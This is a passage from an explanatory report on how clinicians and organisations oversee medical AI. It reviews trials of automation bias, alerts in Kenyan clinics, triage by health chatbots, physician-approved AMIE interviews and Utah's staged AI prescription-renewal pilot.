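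Qazi and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so their result combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues separated the two. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians made the right diagnosis 73.0 percent of the time without AI. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to guard against flawed AI. In an accompanying editorial, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Khera and colleagues warned that the usual time pressures would probably make such errors worse.

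### Experience as a protection

In a 2023 experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside simulated suggestions presented as AI output. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Experience therefore helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

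Clinicians also defer to wrong software outputs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and people defer more when an output is hard to verify.

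### What these experiments cannot measure

The experiments are better evidence of what happens when advice is wrong than of how much harm a tool does overall, because a hospital would soon stop using a tool with such high error rates. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the advice that one group could consult, and the simulated mammography software was wrong 30 percent of the time. If flawed advice lowers accuracy by 37 points in each affected case but only 5 percent of the advice is flawed, the average loss is just under 2 points, which good advice in the other cases could outweigh.

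Written cases also prevent doctors from questioning the patient again or repeating a test, as they might when a recommendation looks odd. On the other hand, the participants in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes to think about each case, whereas an entire consultation in the Kenyan clinics described below took a median of 11 minutes.

The results of AI support in mammography can be different in practice. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Its results are compatible with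 the mammography experiment, since radiologists could be easily misled by wrong suggestions and still benefit from software that is usually right.

### A warning cue from other models

The Pakistani researchers then tested a way to make doctors more suspicious of the recommendations that deserve it. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a warning cue. The physicians again had six written cases, with serious errors planted in three of the recommendations. Those who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, but the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be large or close to zero.

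The cue has two parts. A general reminder at the top of the panel shows how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, and a colored light rates the recommendation for the case at hand. According to the registry entry reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. Red means the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is between that level and 100 percent, and green means all three ratings are 100 percent.

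Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 percent and it recommends an antibiotic. If the three models give ratings of 95, 90 and 40, the average is 75 and the light is red, which gives the physician a reason to recheck the recommendation. But if the ratings are 100, 100 and 75, the average is about 92 and the light is orange, so the one lower rating makes little difference. A designer who worried more about missed errors than false warnings could use the lowest rating instead of the average.

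The cue fails when the models share an error. If all three learned the same outdated treatment, they will rate it highly, and the physician will see an orange or green light beside bad advice, which could be worse than having no cue. The risk is higher because one of the raters belongs to the same model family as the adviser. All three also fail if the case description omits a crucial fact, such as a recent kidney test.

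The trial may have made the cue look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers chose which errors to plant, and other models may find these easy to recognise. GPT-5.1 is more likely to miss errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the other two models may be as well. Before buying such a cue, a hospital could collect real errors from its own software and count how many turn the light red. The trial also tested the colours and the general reminder together, so it cannot show whether the colours add anything.

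### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and software called AI Consult checks them, reversing the usual order of advice and review. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who treat patients independently after three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

AI Consult runs in the background of the electronic record. When a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and clicks elsewhere, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model flagged no concerns. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, and the clinician can open or ignore it. A red alert pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to change anything.

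*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. Because errors were so common, even an imperfect checker had many chances to help.

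The gains depended on how clinicians used the software as well as on the software itself. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3 percent lower with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues to coach clinicians, showed them examples of alerts that had improved care, and told each one how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. It also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because an alert about a prescription is little use once the patient has collected the drug. The larger reductions came after these changes.

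OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The raters judged written records, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes instead of better care. They also agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

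A randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports results for 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, and its estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

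Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records judged the decisions in the AI group to be better. The odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 71 percent higher in that group, and the result for diagnosis was similar. This may not have had a clear effect on patients because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks even if their treatment was not ideal. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions.

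Individual patients may still benefit. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said she would have missed it "on any other day". The trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm, although reviewers did not attribute any of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the Gates Foundation funded the trial, and cautions that the findings may not apply in richer countries where care is already good.

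In the trial, an expert panel checked 1,000 red alerts. The panel considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Yet clinicians followed it fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. Still, the figures suggest that clinicians often failed to follow sound advice fully, which is a very different problem from the automation bias in the Pakistani trial.

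Differences in design probably explain part of the contrast. The physicians in Pakistan saw a complete answer from ChatGPT to a case they had not yet solved, so accepting it saved effort. AI Consult's advice came after Penda's clinicians had reached a decision and perhaps explained it to the patient, so accepting it created more work.

### Alert fatigue and override rates

People pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that are wrong or unimportant. This is called alert fatigue, and it means that a more sensitive alert can prevent fewer errors. Suppose software checks 1,000 prescriptions, of which 20 are hazardous:

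| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous prescriptions that trigger an alert | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Safe prescriptions that trigger an alert | 98 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 16% | 58% |
| Assumed share of correct alerts that clinicians act on | 20% | 80% |
| Hazardous prescriptions corrected | About 4 | About 11 |

The strict setting misses four more hazards, but nearly three times as many get corrected. The shares that clinicians act on are invented for this example, so a clinic would need to measure its own.

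Penda encountered this problem while testing AI Consult. Early versions showed too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to satisfy them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Because of a programming fault, acknowledging one alert also made the software check the section the clinician was still typing, which could trigger another. Penda also found that clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming, so it added the green tick to tell them they could move on.

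Alert fatigue shows up as a high override rate, the share of alerts after which the clinician leaves the decision unchanged. Penda tracked a related measure, the share of visits in which the software's last response in any category was still red. At first this share was 35 to 40 percent for clinicians with the tool and similar for colleagues without it, for whom the software silently recorded the alerts it would have shown. The alerts were therefore having little effect. After coaching and technical improvements, the share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

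Clinicians may override an alert because they did not see it, closed it without reading it, or read it and disagreed, and an override rate does not distinguish between these reasons. If a pharmacist or senior clinician reads a sample of overridden alerts and finds that most were wrong, the clinic should change the software. If most were right, the clinic should find out whether clinicians have time to respond and whether the alert arrives early enough. It should also look at individual clinicians, because an average can hide a few who ignore every alert. At Penda, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end of the study, while most of their colleagues improved.

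An override rate of zero would also be worrying. A clinician who obeyed all 1,000 alerts in the Penda review would have followed 42 pieces of unsafe or inappropriate advice.

### Comparing design choices

A hospital can often choose when the software gives its advice and what appears beside it.

| Design choice | How it could help | Evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician commits to a judgement first | They have their own answer to compare with the advice | Mixed | Little, if they would write the plan anyway |
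| The software speaks up only when it disagrees | Clinicians save their attention for doubtful decisions | Fewer errors at Penda, but no proven effect on patients' health | None in most visits; the median consultation at Penda was 11 minutes with or without the tool |
| The software shows its sources | The clinician can check the advice more easily | Indirect | Perhaps a minute or two for each source opened |
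| The software shows its confidence | Clinicians look harder at doubtful advice | A gain of 7.6 points on written cases | Seconds, plus the time to investigate a warning |
| Clinicians give reasons for overrides | They have to think before dismissing an alert | None from the trials described here | Perhaps ten seconds for each override |

Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting AI, but presents this as part of a conceptual framework, not a proven remedy. In the trial of 70 clinicians described earlier, those who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well as those who saw it second. However, that AI was usually right, so agreeing with it early helped. Forming a hypothesis first should help mainly when the advice is wrong, which a trial with planted errors could test. The opposite design offers suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the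 patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of such a tool, found signs of overreliance.

The main weakness of showing advice only on disagreement is that clinicians may take silence as approval. At Penda, physician raters found treatment errors in 34 percent of visits where AI Consult's final response on treatment was green and 68 percent where it was red. Errors were less common with green responses, but green did not mean that the treatment was right. For diagnostic tests, the colours were no guide, with errors in about 30 percent of visits whichever colour the clinician last saw.

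Sources are more useful than explanations, because a clinician can check a guideline without relying on the software that cited it. An explanation may just make a wrong answer more persuasive. When Jabbour and colleagues added explanations to the biased AI's predictions, clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. The format of an explanation may matter, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that researchers have largely neglected how language models' explanations influence physicians. Links to sources may also help the software meet the FDA's independent-review criterion.

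If a doctor must spend ten seconds typing a reason to reject advice but can accept it with one click, a busy doctor has an incentive to accept. For high-risk drugs, a hospital could instead ask for a short reason whether the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. For minor warnings, removing the alert would be better than collecting hundreds of entries reading "not relevant".

### Reviewing one antibiotic recommendation

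Suppose a 78-year-old woman has a bladder infection. The software recommends nitrofurantoin, a common first choice, at the usual dose, and links to a guideline. Her latest blood test puts her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, at 28, while healthy young adults usually have a value of 90 or more. Prescribing guidance generally advises against nitrofurantoin at this level because too little reaches the urine to treat the infection reliably, and more stays in the body, where it can damage nerves. Because the recommendation suits most people with a bladder infection, a clinician could easily accept it without noticing that her kidney function makes it a poor choice.

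Her doctor could review it as follows:

1. Before opening the advice, write down a provisional plan and the facts that could rule out a drug. Here these include kidney function, allergies, other medicines and earlier urine tests. A doctor who has no plan yet should still list the facts.
2. Check which facts the software used. It may have an eGFR of 61 from last year, or none at all if another hospital did the recent test. In either case, enter the new result and run the software again.
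3. Compare the drug, the dose and the length of treatment with the plan, one at a time. A suitable drug can still come with an unsuitable dose.
4. Open the guideline and find what it says about poor kidney function. The software may have quoted the general advice on bladder infections accurately and missed the exception.
5. Settle any remaining doubt with a pharmacist or an official prescribing reference. Asking the same model whether it is sure is a weak check, and another model may share its error.
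6. Check the replacement just as carefully. Trimethoprim, another common choice, can raise blood potassium, and so can lisinopril and weak kidneys. A doctor who rejects nitrofurantoin and prescribes trimethoprim out of habit may expose the patient to a greater danger.
7. Record the decision and the reason, for example "eGFR 28, nitrofurantoin unsuitable". The next clinician will then know why the patient did not receive the usual drug, and whoever maintains the software can look for the fault.

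The review might take two or three minutes, mostly for steps 4 and 5. A doctor could reasonably skip those two steps when the plan and the advice agree, the drug is low-risk and nothing on the list from step 1 rules it out. Agreement alone is not enough, because if the doctor had also planned to prescribe nitrofurantoin, only the kidney result on the list would prompt them to reconsider.

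## Overseeing patient-facing health apps

The doctor who rejected nitrofurantoin for the 78-year-old patient had her recent kidney test result and knew it mattered. If the patient asks a health app about her bladder infection, she has to supply the facts herself, and she may not know that her kidneys are relevant. She also has to interpret the answer and decide whether to act on it. If the advice is wrong, she may be the only person who could notice, even though she asked the app because she did not know the answer.

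No clinician takes part in a patient's conversation with a health app, so the organisation that runs the app has to decide in advance which cases a clinician will see, and whether that happens before or after the patient acts.

### What happened when members of the public used chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people assess medical scenarios with a chatbot's help. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The researchers gave these to 1,298 adults in the UK, who chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever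 they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

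In the transcripts, the models named a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, compared with about 95 percent when they had the whole scenario. This was partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary facts, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

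People also sometimes left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the software had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39 percent were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestion. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which limited what the model could usefully say.

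The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are considerably better. A model that asks more questions could recover some of the facts that people leave out, but it is less clear that a more knowledgeable model would help people choose between its suggestions. The participants were also not ill, and they had their symptoms in writing. A frightened patient might read the answer more carefully, but she would have to work out for herself which sensations to mention.

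Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, an inexpensive method that developers often use. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, more often than the real people did, and their scores on each scenario did not predict which conditions real people would miss. An organisation buying an app should therefore ask the developer for results from real users, and treat scores from examinations or simulated patients as evidence only about the model.

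### How well chatbots judge urgency

The most dangerous error a patient-facing health app can make is to tell someone with an emergency that it can wait. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, run within days of the launch, of how the chatbot judged urgency. The researchers used 30 scenarios, each written once with measurements such as blood results and once without. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the message contained a remark meant to sway the judgement, which produced 960 answers in total. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitoring at home) to D (going to the emergency department now), and could not ask questions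 first.

ChatGPT Health was widely reported to have under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the physicians who set the correct answers. That figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about two scenarios. The software under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It did not under-triage any of the four emergencies with more obvious signs (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) in 128 answers. The rate across all six scenarios is 17 percent. Neither 52 nor 17 percent is a good estimate for an app's real users, because the rate depends heavily on which emergencies they have.

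In the asthma case, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and the measurements pointed to impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health repeatedly noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised patients who already looked gravely ill, but missed that this one was getting worse. An app that checked on the patient again an hour later might do better than one that judges a single message.

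When the patient could safely have stayed at home, the software also recommended more care than necessary in 65 percent of answers, and in 95 percent when the message contained no measurements.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, so they gave the basic version of each original scenario to six other models and varied the format.

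| Format for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases | Share under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer must be a letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it, answer must be a letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it, answer in free text | 50% |

The format clearly matters. A more natural conversation did not make the models look safer here, although it had in an earlier experiment by the same team. In that experiment, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for a different asthma case in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

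The 50 percent figure is also less alarming than it looks, because every free-text answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the scorers classed with "within 24 to 48 hours". And 60 percent of the free-text answers made the decision depend on something the patient had to check or report. For example, an answer might say to go to the emergency department if the inhaler does not help within 20 minutes. That can be good advice, and a real chatbot could follow up in its next message. But it leaves the last step of the judgement to the patient, and in Bean and colleagues' transcripts, fewer than half of the people who left out facts at the start supplied more later.

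### Three ways to involve a clinician

An organisation can let the app advise patients without any clinician, have it pass certain cases to one, or require a clinician to approve the plan before the patient receives it.

| Arrangement | When a clinician sees the case | Who could catch bad advice before the patient acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with no clinician | Only if the patient seeks one | The patient | She may not recognise an error |
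| Escalation on defined triggers | After a trigger, such as chest pain or low confidence | A clinician for escalated cases, the patient for the rest | Emergencies that set off no trigger |
| Approval after an AI interview | Before the patient receives a plan | The clinician | Delay, and questions that the app did not ask |

Health apps are suitable for giving advice without a clinician when a mistake is unlikely to delay care. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* mentions summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor's visit. If the questions show a misunderstanding, the doctor can correct it at the visit.

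Health apps escalate conversations to clinicians in different ways. Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk tasks, such as reminding people to take their medicines, and the agents hand patients over to nurses. The mental health chatbot Therabot can transfer a conversation to a clinician within minutes. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. This is closer to continuous supervision than to escalation, and it requires doctors to be on duty whenever patients are using the chatbot.

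### Physician approval after an AI interview

Google researchers designed a version of AMIE, the company's conversational system, that separates the interview from the advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call the arrangement asynchronous oversight, because the physician does not have to be present during the interview. It works as follows:

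1. AMIE interviews the patient by text, but may not suggest a diagnosis or treatment for that patient. A second program checks each message for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary.
2. AMIE summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.
3. It writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits either document, and then sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

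The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview.

They approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of scenarios. Independent physicians rated the overall result favourably in 68 percent of AMIE's cases, compared with 43 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35 percent for the early-career physicians. The task was unfamiliar to the human interviewers, since clinicians do not normally take a history without giving an opinion. Reviewing a case took about 40 percent less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The saving over a spoken visit could be smaller, because typing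 is slow.

The physicians' edits did not reliably improve AMIE's work. Independent raters judged that edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about 4 of 60 scenarios (7 percent) and reduced it in about 13 (22 percent). This resembles the earlier calculation, in which a reviewer of accurate software introduces more errors than they fix. Vedadi and colleagues offer other explanations. The overseers had no special training for the task, and they may have pictured a clinic with different tests available from the one the raters had in mind. Some edits also added warnings about when to seek urgent care, which did not count toward the diagnosis ratings.

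The physicians could consistently correct details that AMIE had invented, probably because the transcript was on the same screen. A clinic using this arrangement could therefore ask its physicians to focus on checking the facts, the safety of the plan and the warnings to the patient, and to change the diagnosis only if they can write down a reason.

A physician cannot check answers to questions that AMIE never asked. AMIE covered 64 percent of the warning symptoms on the researchers' checklists, more than either human group. Even a good clinician would not ask about every item, but some of the missing questions may have mattered. In interviews after the study, the overseeing physicians said the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. A clinic can fix this by giving the reviewing physician the patient's phone number and time to call.

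### AMIE with real patients

The actors worked from symptoms the researchers had written. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 real patients used AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Google's parent company funded both studies.

The oversight was much stricter. A physician watched every conversation live by video link and could interrupt if the patient or anyone else was at risk of harm, or if the patient became upset by the conversation or asked to stop. Afterwards the physician corrected any errors with the patient. Unlike the version tested with actors, AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses during the chat, but presented them as topics to discuss at the appointment. The study therefore tested a supervised conversation followed by a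 visit, and does not show how well later approval works with real patients.

The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3 percent. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, although its first suggestion was right in only 56 percent. Blinded physicians rated AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as those of the patients' own clinicians, but less practical and less cost-effective.

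These results provide little evidence about emergencies, because clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. The supervisors spoke up about the content of three conversations. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an urgent condition, and in another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied whether AMIE can safely direct real patients to emergency care.

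The study also found a gap in the planned human review. In 16 of the 60 completed surveys, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient. Research staff had to email the documents, and a direct link to the medical record would probably help. But an organisation that relies on clinicians to read the AI's interview should record whether they opened it.

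### Choosing when to escalate

An app's escalation trigger can be set to send more or fewer cases to a clinician. Its sensitivity is the share of emergencies that it escalates, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it does not. If 1,000 people use the app in a day and 20 of them have an emergency, sensitivity is calculated from those 20 and specificity from the other 980.

| | Cautious setting | Lenient setting |
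|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Emergencies escalated | 19 | 16 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 4 |
| Other cases escalated | 98 of 980 | About 20 of 980 |
| Total sent to clinicians | 117 | About 36 |
| Clinician time at five minutes a case | Almost 10 hours | 3 hours |

The cautious setting catches three more emergencies and sends about 81 more cases to clinicians, or 27 extra cases for each additional emergency. Reviewing those 27 cases takes a little over two hours, which most organisations would consider a good use of a nurse's time if the alternative was an untreated stroke.

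But the benefit depends on how quickly someone answers. Suppose the 1,000 users arrive at random over ten hours and one clinician handles the queue, averaging five minutes a case, or 12 cases an hour. The lenient setting produces fewer than four cases an hour, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes. The cautious setting produces almost 12 an hour, which leaves almost no time to catch up when several cases arrive together. If this continued indefinitely, the average wait would exceed three hours. The queue wouldn't grow that long in ten hours, but an emergency could still wait behind a dozen patients with sore throats. A second clinician would cut the average wait to less than two minutes.

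So an organisation that chooses the cautious setting without enough staff to handle the escalations may delay help for the emergencies it catches. It should ask the developer how many escalations to expect at the busiest hour and decide who will answer them. A nurse could handle most of them if they can call the patient, open the record and reach a doctor. The queue should put the most urgent cases first. When the signs are obvious, such as a drooping face and slurred speech, the app should tell the user to call an ambulance immediately and alert the clinician at the same time. The clinician can then phone to check that the user has understood and called.

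The sensitivity figure also holds only if users report the relevant symptoms. If 5 of the 20 people with an emergency leave out the one symptom that would trigger the app, the cautious app catches about 14 of the other 15 and misses about 6 in total. That is more than the lenient app would miss if everyone reported their symptoms fully. Asking everyone directly about a few warning signs, such as facial swelling in people who take lisinopril, may prevent more harm than lowering the threshold.

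### What to specify before launch

Whoever deploys the app should settle the following points in writing and test each with real users. These points apply whether or not the app is legally a medical device.

- **Excluded conditions.** List the patients and problems that the app will not handle, and where it will send them instead. A check at sign-up is not enough. In the Boston study, two patients turned out during the chat to have an excluded concern, one about pregnancy and one about mental health, because the reason recorded for their appointment was not what they really wanted to discuss.
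- **Crisis response.** Define what the app does when someone mentions suicide, and test it with irrelevant details added. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis notice in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 conversations without medical measurements and in none of the 16 that included them. Across all seven scenarios, it appeared in 41 of 224 conversations. The notice should also give a phone number that works where the user is.
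- **Response times.** Set a limit for each level of urgency, counted from the user's message and not from when a clinician opens the case. Decide what happens when the limit passes, for example that the case goes to a second clinician and the app tells the user to seek care elsewhere. An app that withholds advice until a physician approves it needs an exception for emergencies, because a patient with chest pain cannot wait for approval.
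- **What the user is told about human involvement.** "Reviewed by doctors" could mean that a doctor checks each answer, reads a sample next month or once helped to write the questions. A clearer notice would be: "No clinician has read this advice. A nurse will read your answers by 6 pm today." The app should not say that the user's doctor has seen the conversation unless the record shows that the doctor opened it.
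- **Behaviour when nobody is available.** At night, or when the queue is full, the app should tell the user before the interview starts that nobody will read it until a stated time. It can still give general information and direct people to emergency services. It should not accept a case that needs a clinician and leave the user waiting for a reply, since a person who believes that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere.

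## Handing a clinical decision to AI in stages: prescription renewal in Utah

Utah is testing whether to let an app renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the pilot on January 6. Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors, supplies the software. At first, Doctronic's physicians approve every renewal. If the state is satisfied with the early results, the software may send renewals straight to pharmacies, and physicians will check them afterwards.

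### What the state waived

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. However, under Utah Code, a "regulatory mitigation agreement" permits a company to use AI despite a law that might otherwise prevent it. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title still includes the word "draft".

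The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed that for 12 months it would not take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions with AI. It also agreed not to discipline a physician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. Telehealth providers in Utah usually must produce a medical record for the patient, but the software does not have to. The waiver covers only renewals and lasts only while Doctronic keeps to the terms. It does not affect a patient's right to sue, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

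### From the request to the pharmacy

Lisinopril is on the list of eligible drugs, so the 62-year-old patient could use the service if she lived in Utah. Under the agreement, her request would go through these steps:

1. She opens a free account, reads a notice that she is dealing with AI, and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to hers.
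3. The software checks her prescription history with Surescripts, a national prescription network. If a newer prescription has a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
4. The software asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due.
5. It applies clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

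She can ask for a physician at any point, and after a limited number of renewals she has to see a clinician.

The first three steps protect well against renewing the wrong drug or renewing it for the wrong person. The fourth depends on what she knows and chooses to report. Surescripts won't show the ibuprofen she buys without a prescription, and she may truthfully say she had a blood test without knowing her potassium was high.

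The pharmacist sees a label identifying the renewal as AI-generated and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the only professional who handles the prescription before the patient takes the drug. A pharmacist may spot an interaction with another drug from the same pharmacy, but usually doesn't have the patient's blood results or conversation with the software. The patient's own doctor may not hear about the renewal, because Doctronic reports renewals to Surescripts but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

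### The eligible drugs

The original list had 192 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and vitamins. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the state has since removed butalbital (a barbiturate used in headache pills) and flecainide (a heart-rhythm drug), leaving 190.

The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The state says the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes levothyroxine, metformin, spironolactone and lisinopril, and doctors commonly use blood tests to monitor patients on these drugs. It also includes ketorolac, a painkiller whose tablets patients should take for no more than five days. The list gives no doses or forms, so this entry may refer to ketorolac eye drops.

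### The three phases

| Phase in the signed agreement | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has acted |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

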